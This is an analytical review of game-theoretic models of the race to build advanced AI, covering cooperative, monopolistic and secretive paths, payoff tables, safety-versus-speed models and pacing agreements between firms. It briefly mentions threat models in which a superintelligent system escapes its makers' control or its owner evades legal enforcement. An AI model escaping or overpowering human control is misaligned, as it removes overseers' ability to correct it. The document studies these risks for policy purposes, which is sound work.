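# Can AI developers stop racing? The stability of cooperative, monopolistic and quiet paths to advanced AI

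## The three proposed paths and what it means for one to be stable

An AI race is a contest in which a developer gains by reaching a capability before its rivals and can go faster by spending less on safety. The contestants are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, backed by the governments of the United States and China. Most writers take the prize to be superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task. Such a system might also cause a disaster, which would harm people beyond the developer responsible. Researchers and officials have proposed several ways out of the race, but it is hard to tell whether each would last once every party followed its own interest.

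Companies and states stand to gain different things from reaching advanced AI first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models ordinary commercial competition between two firms, whose profits rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. For states, the stakes are military. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a belief that the first country to reach advanced AI could dominate the world. It cites a commission advising the US Congress that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build it.

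Safety work takes time and computing power. A company that tests a model for dangerous behaviour before release sells it later, and the chips that run the tests cannot train the next model at the same time. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) therefore treat safety as a tax on capability in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In remarks accompanying the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that safety and capability can be separated so neatly, because customers may reward careful companies, and AI built to work closely with people may need safety work to be useful at all. Some safety work surely does benefit the company in this way, so the race concerns only the safety work that does not.

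This contest differs from a race to market a new drug because the developers share the risk of disaster. If one developer loses control of a superintelligent system, its rivals suffer too, so each developer leaves the danger it creates for others out of its own calculations. Economists would call this a hazard externality. Yet each developer would also suffer in the disaster, which gives all of them some reason to hold back. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes the difficulty as "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

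Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, disputes that developers are in a race in the sense that matters. She wrote in April 2026 that many people are building AI very fast, but this does not mean that going fast best serves their own interests. In the same way, people can play hard at chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Her point is good, and it means that we cannot infer developers' incentives from their behaviour.

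### The three paths

On the cooperative path, rival developers or states limit their speed or set common safety standards, either because they have agreed to or because each expects the others to do the same. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed one such plan, which would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The monopolistic path needs one project, whether private, national or joint, to be so far ahead of its rivals, or so well protected from them, that it can slow down without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a safety argument for such a lead in the "The Free World Must Prevail" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too" and that a tight race carries the greatest risks.

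On the quiet path, a leading project hides its capabilities or progress so that it can work on safety without provoking rivals to speed up. For example, a company might automate most of its research six months before outsiders expect anyone to, keep this secret, and spend those months learning to control what it has built.

Real proposals often mix these paths. If several states merge their efforts into one project, they cooperate with each other but act as a monopolist towards everyone else, and if they hide their results they are also on the quiet path. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams that trade safety for speed, recommends such mergers because in most of its cases fewer and friendlier teams take fewer risks. A merger does not remove the old rivalry, though, because a member can still use the project's ideas in a secret programme of its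 own.

### Equilibrium, and what can upset it

An arrangement is stable if no party gains by leaving it unilaterally, given what the others do and can find out. This is based on the idea of an equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is its best reply to the others' strategies. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the definition doesn't determine which one they choose. An equilibrium also isn't necessarily desirable, since all-out racing can be a very stable one.

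Stability also depends on whether rivals can detect a breach, since they cannot respond to one they have not noticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

A path can fail because a member defects, as when a signatory to a slowdown secretly trains a larger model. It can also fail because an outsider catches up. A slowdown among American companies does not slow a Chinese company that never joined, and a monopolist loses some of its lead each day it pauses. Finally, a path can fail because someone discovers what a project had hidden. Discovery ends the quiet path, and it can also end an agreement if the hidden activity was a breach. All three threats apply to every path, but the cooperative path is most exposed to defection, the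 monopolistic path to an outsider catching up, and the quiet path to discovery.

### A game with numbers

In an example with invented figures, each of two developers, A and B, must either race or restrain itself. A developer that wins the race gains 10 points and the loser gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5 points on average. If both restrain themselves, they share a slower and safer technology worth 6 points to each. The chance of disaster is 20 per cent if one developer races alone and 30 per cent if both race. If there is a disaster, each developer loses 10 points, whoever caused it.

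A lone racer then expects 10 − 2 = 8 points, while its restrained rival expects −2. If both race, each expects 5 − 3 = 2. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first.

| Disaster costs 10 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| A races | 8, −2 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and minus 2 by holding back. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and the same holds for B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for both to race.

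Now raise the cost of a disaster from 10 points to 30 and leave everything else alone.

| Disaster costs 30 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | −6, 4 |
| A races | 4, −6 | −4, −4 |

If B restrains itself, A now does better to restrain itself too (6 against 4). If B races, A still does better to race (minus 4 against minus 6). Mutual restraint has become an equilibrium, and mutual racing remains one. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or an assurance game. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), players in a stag hunt defect out of fear that their partner won't cooperate, while those in a prisoner's dilemma defect out of both fear and greed. The greed motive disappears between the two tables because racing against a restrained rival used to earn 2 points more than restraint and now earns 2 points less.

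In the second game, if A thinks B will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 12q − 6 to A and racing is worth 8q − 4, so A should hold back when q is above one half. If the disaster cost is 40, the threshold falls to one fifth. If it is above 50, A should hold back even when it is certain that B will race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, recommend changes of this sort, which lower the trust each party needs before it cooperates. They add that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, so a stag hunt is at least as easy to solve.

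The higher cost made the race a trust dilemma because it also fell on a developer that raced alone. If disaster could come only from two developers racing at once, raising the cost to 30 would instead produce the game of chicken, in which the stable outcomes have one developer racing and the other giving way. Whether the AI race is a trust dilemma therefore depends a good deal on how dangerous it would be to win it unopposed.

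Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that an American race to superintelligence would be very dangerous. The usual case for racing assumes that the winner gains a decisive military advantage. They say this same assumption implies three dangers. A rival that expected such an outcome might attack first. A system able to defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, whoever commanded it could overturn their country's political order. Even a state that raced alone would face the last two dangers, loss of control and the concentration of power. The argument is strong against people who hold the assumption and weaker against someone who expects a valuable but ordinary technology. That person would expect a disaster to do little harm, and the first table may then be nearer the truth.

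Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern in a fuller model, in which two states either race or pause and a state that wins by racing runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states are equally capable, the stakes are winner-takes-all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, racing is the only stable outcome in the model until the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a trust dilemma. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. The exact thresholds depend on assumed inputs, so I would not rely on them, but the three regions come in the same order as in the simple game.

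They also find a case relevant to the monopolistic path. A state with a large enough lead may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind keeps racing because cutting corners is its only chance of winning.

All of this assumes that the two sides agree about the danger. If even one developer is not worried enough, the trust dilemma disappears for both. Suppose A believes a disaster would mean a loss of 10 points and B believes it would mean a loss of 30. A races whatever B does. B would have held back with a rival who shared its view, but it sees that A will race, so it races too.

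*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces the distinction to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who in 1978 analysed arms build-ups both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt.

### Bostrom's early statement of the problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out most of these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the size of the front-runner's lead depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, many projects will advance side by side. If it takes some time in between, a modest lead can grow. In one of his examples, a project needs nine months to reach the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start therefore finishes three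 months before its follower reaches the nine-month point.

For comparison, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted. The gap between the first country getting a technology and the second getting it ranged from about one month, for human spaceflight, to about 60 months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union got the atomic bomb 49 months after the United States.

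Critics doubted that any AI project could get so far ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to them in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarised their case as being that sudden jumps in technology are rare, rivals copy and steal, and coalitions form against the leader. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a middle position in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He agreed that a very fast change could give one project a decisive lead, especially if it surprised everyone else, but saw little reason to expect such a lead otherwise.

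Bostrom was undecided about whether an AI project could be kept secret. An ordinary software company could serve as a front for one, and only skilled analysts reading its code would notice. But the people capable of such work can be traced through their papers, conference talks and colleagues, so a government that took the matter seriously could watch them. He also noticed that a race can happen without an actual rival. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one.

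Bostrom favoured early collaboration, while nobody yet knows who will win and each party gives up little by promising to share the gains. *Superintelligence 28* notes that he thought a joint international project would require a nearly infeasible level of security, and might mean cutting the scientists off from the outside world. Brundage replied that such secrecy makes less sense if building AI turns out to be a long, incremental process.

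### What would count as evidence

Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, so seeing developers race doesn't show which game they are in. The games differ when a developer has good reason to believe its rivals will hold back. It still races in a prisoner's dilemma but stops in a trust dilemma.

Statements of support are weak evidence that the cooperative path is stable until someone gives something up. Stronger evidence would be a developer slowing down while a rival was close behind, and the rival seeing this and slowing too. An agreement that survived the discovery of a breach would also suggest stability. Evidence against it would include secret training runs by members, pledges that left everyone's speed unchanged, or outsiders closing the gap while members waited.

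A monopolist needs a lead longer than the safety work takes, and must use that lead to do the work. Evidence against this path includes followers catching up within a few months, a leader using a comfortable lead to go even faster, whether or not anyone ever catches it, and rivals who would rather sabotage the leader than let it win.

The quiet path is the hardest to judge. Successful secret projects stay hidden while they last, so the public record of recent years will contain too many failures, and old projects whose archives are now open are better evidence. Even if a project stays secret, the path also requires that rivals not speed up in the meantime, and they may race against what they imagine. Katzke and Futerman think a state project on the necessary scale probably could not stay hidden. Keeping rivals ignorant of each other's capabilities can also get in the way of the trust an agreement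 needs, as Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote, even though their model favours such ignorance.

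## Models in which developers trade safety for speed

In the games above, each developer either races or holds back. Real developers can also give up a little safety to gain a little time. Armstrong and colleagues modeled this choice in a 2016 journal article, and several later models extend theirs.

### A race decided by capability minus safety

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, a number that represents its talent, money and other resources. Each chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that hits every team.

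A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can have high enmity towards a rival it likes if losing would be much worse for it than winning. Enmity is lower when the disaster is worse. If a win is worth 10 points, a loss 0 and a disaster minus 10, the gap between winning and losing is half the gap between winning and disaster, so e is 0.5. If the disaster is worth minus 30, e falls to 0.25.

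Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by a lead of D. The leader picks a safety level s. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability s. To win instead, the runner-up has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, and it can then expect almost s − D. So it undercuts the leader whenever

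s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to undercut it. That level is D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same rule.

For example, the lead might be 0.1 and the enmity 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up could win by choosing a level just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth just under 0.3 to the runner-up, compared with 0.2 for losing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where winning and losing are both worth 0.1 to the runner-up and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The table gives this chance for other leads and enmities.

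| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A lead of 1 equals the speed a team would lose by going from no precautions to complete safety. On the monopolistic path, the leader in the model can adopt complete safety and still win if its lead is at least enmity (e) times that loss of speed. When enmity is low, the lead can be small, because the runner-up would rather lose to a safe rival than win dangerously.

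### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when the teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, teams tend to differ in capability by more than they could gain by skimping on safety. The next table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster in a few cases, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

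| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team then cannot tell whether cutting a corner would win it the race, and it might win without doing so. It takes complete precautions whenever µ is at least e times the number of teams.

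When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. The strongest team still wins, so the outcome is dangerous only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, teams take precautions if they are far apart but cut them almost to nothing if they are nearly level. As µ rises, the chance of a near tie falls in proportion to 1/µ, while the chance that all n teams are weak falls much faster, in proportion to 1/µⁿ. This is why public knowledge is more dangerous in the third row.

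In the first and last rows, the teams are safer knowing everything than knowing only their own capability, so the abstract's claim that danger increases the more the teams know is too strong. The body of the paper acknowledges this for cases where µ and enmity are both low.

Greater enmity always raises the danger, as a comparison of the first two rows suggests. Adding teams usually raises it too, because the front-runner is more likely to have a close rival. But when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can lower the danger. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, since the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. Later models with calibrated figures cover the number of developers in more detail.

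In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins, but research is seldom so predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its parameter m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly a lead in score affects the chance of winning. If m is zero, each team is equally likely to win and nobody gains by skimping on safety. At m = 6, a team ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. The danger generally rises with m. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6.

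On the quiet path, secrecy about capabilities helps when rivals are close and hostile and a small lead will settle the race. When luck matters more or rivals are less hostile, secrecy can do harm, because a weak team that doesn't know its position gambles when it would otherwise have given up. A project with a very large lead would often do better to reveal it. These results assume one-off choices. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress has a further drawback when firms can respond to each other over time.

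Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles. The United States could not check this and believed it was behind, so it rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the model, in which those who think they are behind take risks, but it is weak evidence because Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish races to invent a weapon from races to build more of it, and much of the missile build-up was of the second kind.

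### Which assumptions matter

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, but a losing team can also cause a disaster, for instance by running a dangerous test. When Emery-Xu and colleagues count the loser's precautions too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer. A reckless follower therefore threatens a monopolist even if it never catches up.

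A larger lead may also fail to reduce risk when the rivals are bitter enemies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, deploys a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that related work by Stafford and others found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

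The model also assumes that each unit of safety slows a developer by the same amount. As Brundage pointed out, some safety work may not slow a developer at all, and may even help it. Suppose that developers could reach half of complete safety without losing speed. A runner-up would then gain no speed by dropping below 0.5, and a leader with a lead of 0.1 could always keep a safety level of 0.6, compared with only 0.2 in the worked example. The model's most alarming figures therefore depend on even the first precautions slowing a developer down. On the other hand, teams in the model know how safe they are, whereas a developer that overrated its precautions would run more danger than it intended.

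A more basic disagreement is whether fear of disaster slows developers down. It does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because a worse disaster lowers enmity. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not. He compares what a developer gets by deploying first with what it gets by letting its rival deploy first. If the system is misaligned (it pursues goals its makers did not intend), both developers suffer the same loss whoever deployed it, so the loss cancels out of the comparison. The developer therefore deploys as soon as the prize is worth having, even if it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed.

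The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting would not make anyone safer. Tan means it for a race already under way, and the assumption may be reasonable in the last weeks of a close race. It is much less reasonable when a developer's restraint would give both sides months to work on safety, or would lead its rival to wait as well. The cancellation also fails if a developer thinks its rival is more careless, but in that case the developer has an extra reason to go first. Tan calls this a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. If two developers each believe they are the safer one, both have this extra reason to go first.

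### When developers copy whoever is winning

Everyone in the models so far calculates a best reply. Evolutionary models make a weaker assumption, that developers copy whichever strategy seems to be earning more and occasionally try another at random. The race in these models also lasts many rounds, and developers can earn something in each. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models races between pairs of developers drawn from a larger population. In each round a developer acts safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is free and makes it faster by a factor s. The two divide a small market in each round according to their speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, and the chance of this rises with the share of rounds in which it cut corners. It may also be found out in any round, and then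 it earns nothing for that round.

Each developer follows one of three strategies. It can always act safely, always act unsafely, or start safely and then copy what its opponent did in the previous round.

In a short race the prize is much larger than the earnings from each round, so a developer's payoff depends almost entirely on whether it finishes first. Suppose cutting corners makes a developer s times as fast. Two unsafe developers do worse than two safe ones if the risk of a setback for a developer that is never safe exceeds 1 − 1/s. But unsafe conduct still spreads through the population unless that risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers end up unsafe even though they would be better off if all were safe.

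In this zone, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between 33 and 67 per cent, and a trust dilemma when it is higher. Even in the trust dilemma, the population drifts towards unsafe conduct until the risk reaches 78 per cent, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the whole prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows that the thresholds depend on the details of the game. It uses a newer version, in which all-safe and all-unsafe conduct are both equilibria when the risk is between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent.

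Copying the opponent's last move, a well-known way to sustain cooperation in repeated games, does not help in a short race because the opponent is already ahead by the time the safe developer retaliates. It does help in a long race, where steady earnings matter more than a distant prize. The chance that an unsafe developer is found out also begins to matter in a long race, and the safe and conditional strategies take over unless both that chance and the risk of a setback are low.

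Han and colleagues conclude that regulation can backfire. Where the risk is below the lower threshold, a rule against unsafe conduct only slows innovation that would have left developers better off. In long races with a modest risk, Han and colleagues would even encourage more risk-taking. However, they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. Their results for short races held when they assumed that a setback also hurts other participants in the race, but they leave out harm to the public, which is the main reason for regulating a technology that might cause a catastrophe. Their warning is therefore more convincing for ordinary AI products than for superintelligence.

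Sanctions raise the same difficulty. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can slow down unsafe ones by giving up some of their own speed. This can curb unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, but it also suppresses useful risk-taking where the danger is low. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid this problem.

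A year later, some of the same researchers modelled a more selective sanction in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). Developers choose whether to pledge to act safely, and a pledge takes effect only if both sides make it. Anyone who breaks it faces a penalty, while those who refuse to pledge can cut corners freely. Their opponents can see the refusal, and most of them then stop being safe as well. The scheme reduces unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone without suppressing it where the risk is low, and nobody needs to know in advance how large the risk is.

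The result is encouraging for the cooperative path, but it assumes severe penalties. In one case, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while the developer that punishes it slows only from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat ends up slower. The model also assumes that each side detects a breach by the next round. A pledge would deter cheating much less without prompt detection and a heavy penalty.

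In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers in networks where a few have many connections and most have few. The developers differ in connections and influence but are equally capable. In short races, unsafe conduct becomes less common, though the dilemma zone does not disappear. Well-connected developers tend to be safe, and because they take part in more races and so earn more in total, others copy them. When the model divides each developer's earnings by its number of connections, the effect almost vanishes.

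They then make the best-connected developers always choose safety. In a long race, one such developer in a thousand is usually enough to lead all the others to choose it too. This suggests that a regulator might start with the most influential companies. It is unclear how far the finding applies to frontier AI, where there are only a handful of competing companies rather than a thousand imitators. The leading companies also have the most to gain from winning the race.

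### Sharing the prize

If developers neglect safety because winning is worth so much more than losing, they could agree to narrow that gap. Under a windfall clause, each firm promises to give a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Firms care less about who wins when the winner keeps less, so the clause works like a reduction in enmity.

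In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level was only 0.2. Suppose that both firms value money given to the good causes at 80 per cent of money they keep. A promise to give away five sixths of the prize then lowers effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.1, and the leader can be completely safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.83. The leader gains despite giving away most of the prize, because without the promise it would probably have caused a disaster and got nothing.

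Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join a windfall clause when the race is more dangerous, and that they seldom want to leave once they learn who is ahead. But this applies only before anyone wins. Afterwards the danger has passed and the winner would do better to keep everything, so the clause is not stable by itself. It needs an enforcer that the winner cannot overpower, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a powerful AI might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. The clause also requires a prize that can be divided, as profits can, but it is harder to see how a state would give away five sixths of a military advantage.

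In Tan's model, if the expected loss from a disaster is three times the cost of building the system, the loser must receive about 43 per cent of the prize before developers will wait as long as they jointly should. As the expected loss grows, the required share approaches half. Tan also considers making developers post a deposit, which they forfeit if they deploy a system without a safety certificate. To work on its own, the deposit would have to be twice each developer's loss from a disaster, and he accepts that nobody could pay this in the worst cases. Inspections would reduce the pressure to rush early in the race by showing each developer that its rival was not close to finishing, but they could set off a sprint at the end by showing that the rival was about to finish. Tan would therefore combine inspections with a shared prize.

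Developers could also share discoveries before the race ends. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attributes most of the excess speed in its main calibration to the contest for the prize, and notes that this contest would disappear if every company published its findings immediately. *The IAEA Solution* models a narrower exchange, in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, and the follower does not have to trust the leader to pay it a large sum after winning.

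## Models in which rivals watch and respond

In most of the models so far, a developer decides once how careful to be and then finds out whether it has won. Real developers can see, at least roughly, when a rival slows down or speeds up, and can change their own pace in response. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model when two profit-seeking firms that can do this would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

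### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year at full speed adds 1. A safety threshold, which represents the highest capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is more than 0 and less than 1. The firms do not pay for safety work and cannot speed it up, so they can only give it time.

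The danger depends only on the more capable of the two firms. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk may grow the further the firm is above it. If a system is already above the threshold, pausing leaves some risk until safety catches up.

Suppose the firms are level at the threshold, and one pauses while the other keeps racing. The frontier moves as fast as if both had raced, so the firm that paused has lost ground without lowering the hazard. If a firm with a clear lead pauses, the hazard can fall, at least until the rival overtakes it, because the leader's own capability is the frontier and safety starts to catch up with it.

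### When racing lasts and when pacing lasts

Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, they move along the threshold at speed g without risk, and profits grow at g(α − β) a year.

Take a discount rate of 0.10 a year, net profit growth (α − β) of 0.05 and a safety speed of 0.5. To keep the sums simple, let the hazard be a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Starting level at the threshold, each course is worth the following multiple of a firm's current yearly profit:

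Pacing: 1/(0.10 − 0.5 × 0.05) = 13.3

Racing: 1/(0.10 − 0.05 + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ)

The two are equal when λ is 0.025, or about a 2.5 per cent chance of disaster a year. Pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by 2.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile once it reduces the yearly risk of disaster by at least that much.

A leader gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival, because the rival keeps reducing its profits at full speed. If α is 0.08 and β is 0.03, a leader that slows down alone loses 4 points of growth, so it will do so only if the hazard is above 4 per cent. In general, the cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) for slowing down together and (1 − g)α for slowing down alone. These two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions.

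| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 13.3 | Racing only |
| 2.5% | 13.3 | 13.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 3% | 12.5 | 13.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 5% | 10.0 | 13.3 | Pacing only |

At low hazard, both firms would rather race together than pace together, so neither would gain from an agreement to pace. This holds even at a hazard of 2 per cent a year, at which the chance of disaster reaches one half after about 35 years of racing. The firms count only their own lost profits, and the public would presumably count much more. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they took some of the wider harm into account.

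At intermediate hazard, each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race. Firms can support pacing with the threat that if either ever races, both will race from then on. The threat works because both firms are worse off when both race than when both pace, and because racing is each firm's best reply to a rival that races.

When the hazard is high, a leader would slow down even against a rival that never did, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. This argument applies only when one firm is ahead. If two firms are level and one pauses, the other becomes the leader and then has its own reasons to slow down, though the pause itself does not directly lower the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, provided that safety advances at more than half of full speed and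 the firms discount future profits heavily enough.

Firms must also start pacing in time. If they are already well above the threshold, they face a long and still dangerous pause before safety catches up. With the figures in the table, the longest pause that two equally advanced firms would accept is about 15 months at a 3 per cent hazard and about four and a half years at a 5 per cent hazard. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they do better to keep racing.

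Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms don't have to slow down as much. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one cutoff from 2.5 to 1 per cent and the other from 4 to 1.6 per cent. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### Hidden progress

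So far, each firm can immediately see what the other is doing. But AI companies use their systems internally before releasing them. In an extension of the model, a firm's capability stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, until deployment. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race unseen for that long. By the time its rival reacts, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can never close if both race from then on.

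The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the same figures as before, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about 11 months when the hazard is 2.6 per cent and about five years when it is 3 per cent. From 4 per cent upwards, pacing can survive any lag. These limits assume mild rivalry, in which a rival's full-speed progress costs a firm only 3 per cent of its profit a year. If β is 0.15 and α is 0.20, net profit growth is still 0.05, but the limit at a 3 per cent hazard drops from about five years to under 11 months. Pacing can therefore survive less secrecy when the contest is closer to winner-takes-all.

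This makes it harder to combine the cooperative path with the quiet one. A firm that keeps to a slower pace but hides its internal work looks, from outside, just like a firm that is cheating and has not yet deployed the results, so its rivals have to allow for both possibilities. A firm that wants a slowdown therefore gains by committing to be open about its progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest it could do this through embedded evaluators, such as staff of the testing organisation METR. The evaluators would need to report how fast the firm was moving, but not how its systems worked.

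States face a similar problem. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this trade-off is mild for superintelligence, because the largest training sites are easy to distinguish from ordinary computing and can be kept separate from military systems. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many smaller sites.

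Faster detection isn't always better, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop only permanently and that learn of each other's stopping after a random delay. In this model, advancing the frontier creates the danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. If firms learn of a rival's stop too slowly, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops alone loses too much before its rival notices. If they learn quickly enough, both eventually stop, though each would prefer to stop second.

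They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops. In their numerical example, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. If news takes two units on average, their formulas imply that firms always race when each sees less than about a 9 per cent chance that the other is rational. Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Above 17 per cent, endless racing between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust rises. The thresholds are low because the example assumes a high hazard.

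Faster news can make stopping harder when trust is near the bottom of this range. If stopping is quick to detect, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. When the chance of a rational rival is about 8 per cent, firms can agree to stop at once if news takes longer than about 2.3 units, but not if it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units. Below 0.6 units, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first soon gets a response. The band is narrow, and few people would put the chance of a rational rival that low, but it is a reason to make any monitoring fast.

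### The suicide region

Tan's December 2025 model leads to a much more pessimistic conclusion. In this model, the shared loss from a disaster cancels out of the decision to deploy first. In what he calls the "suicide region", a rational player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

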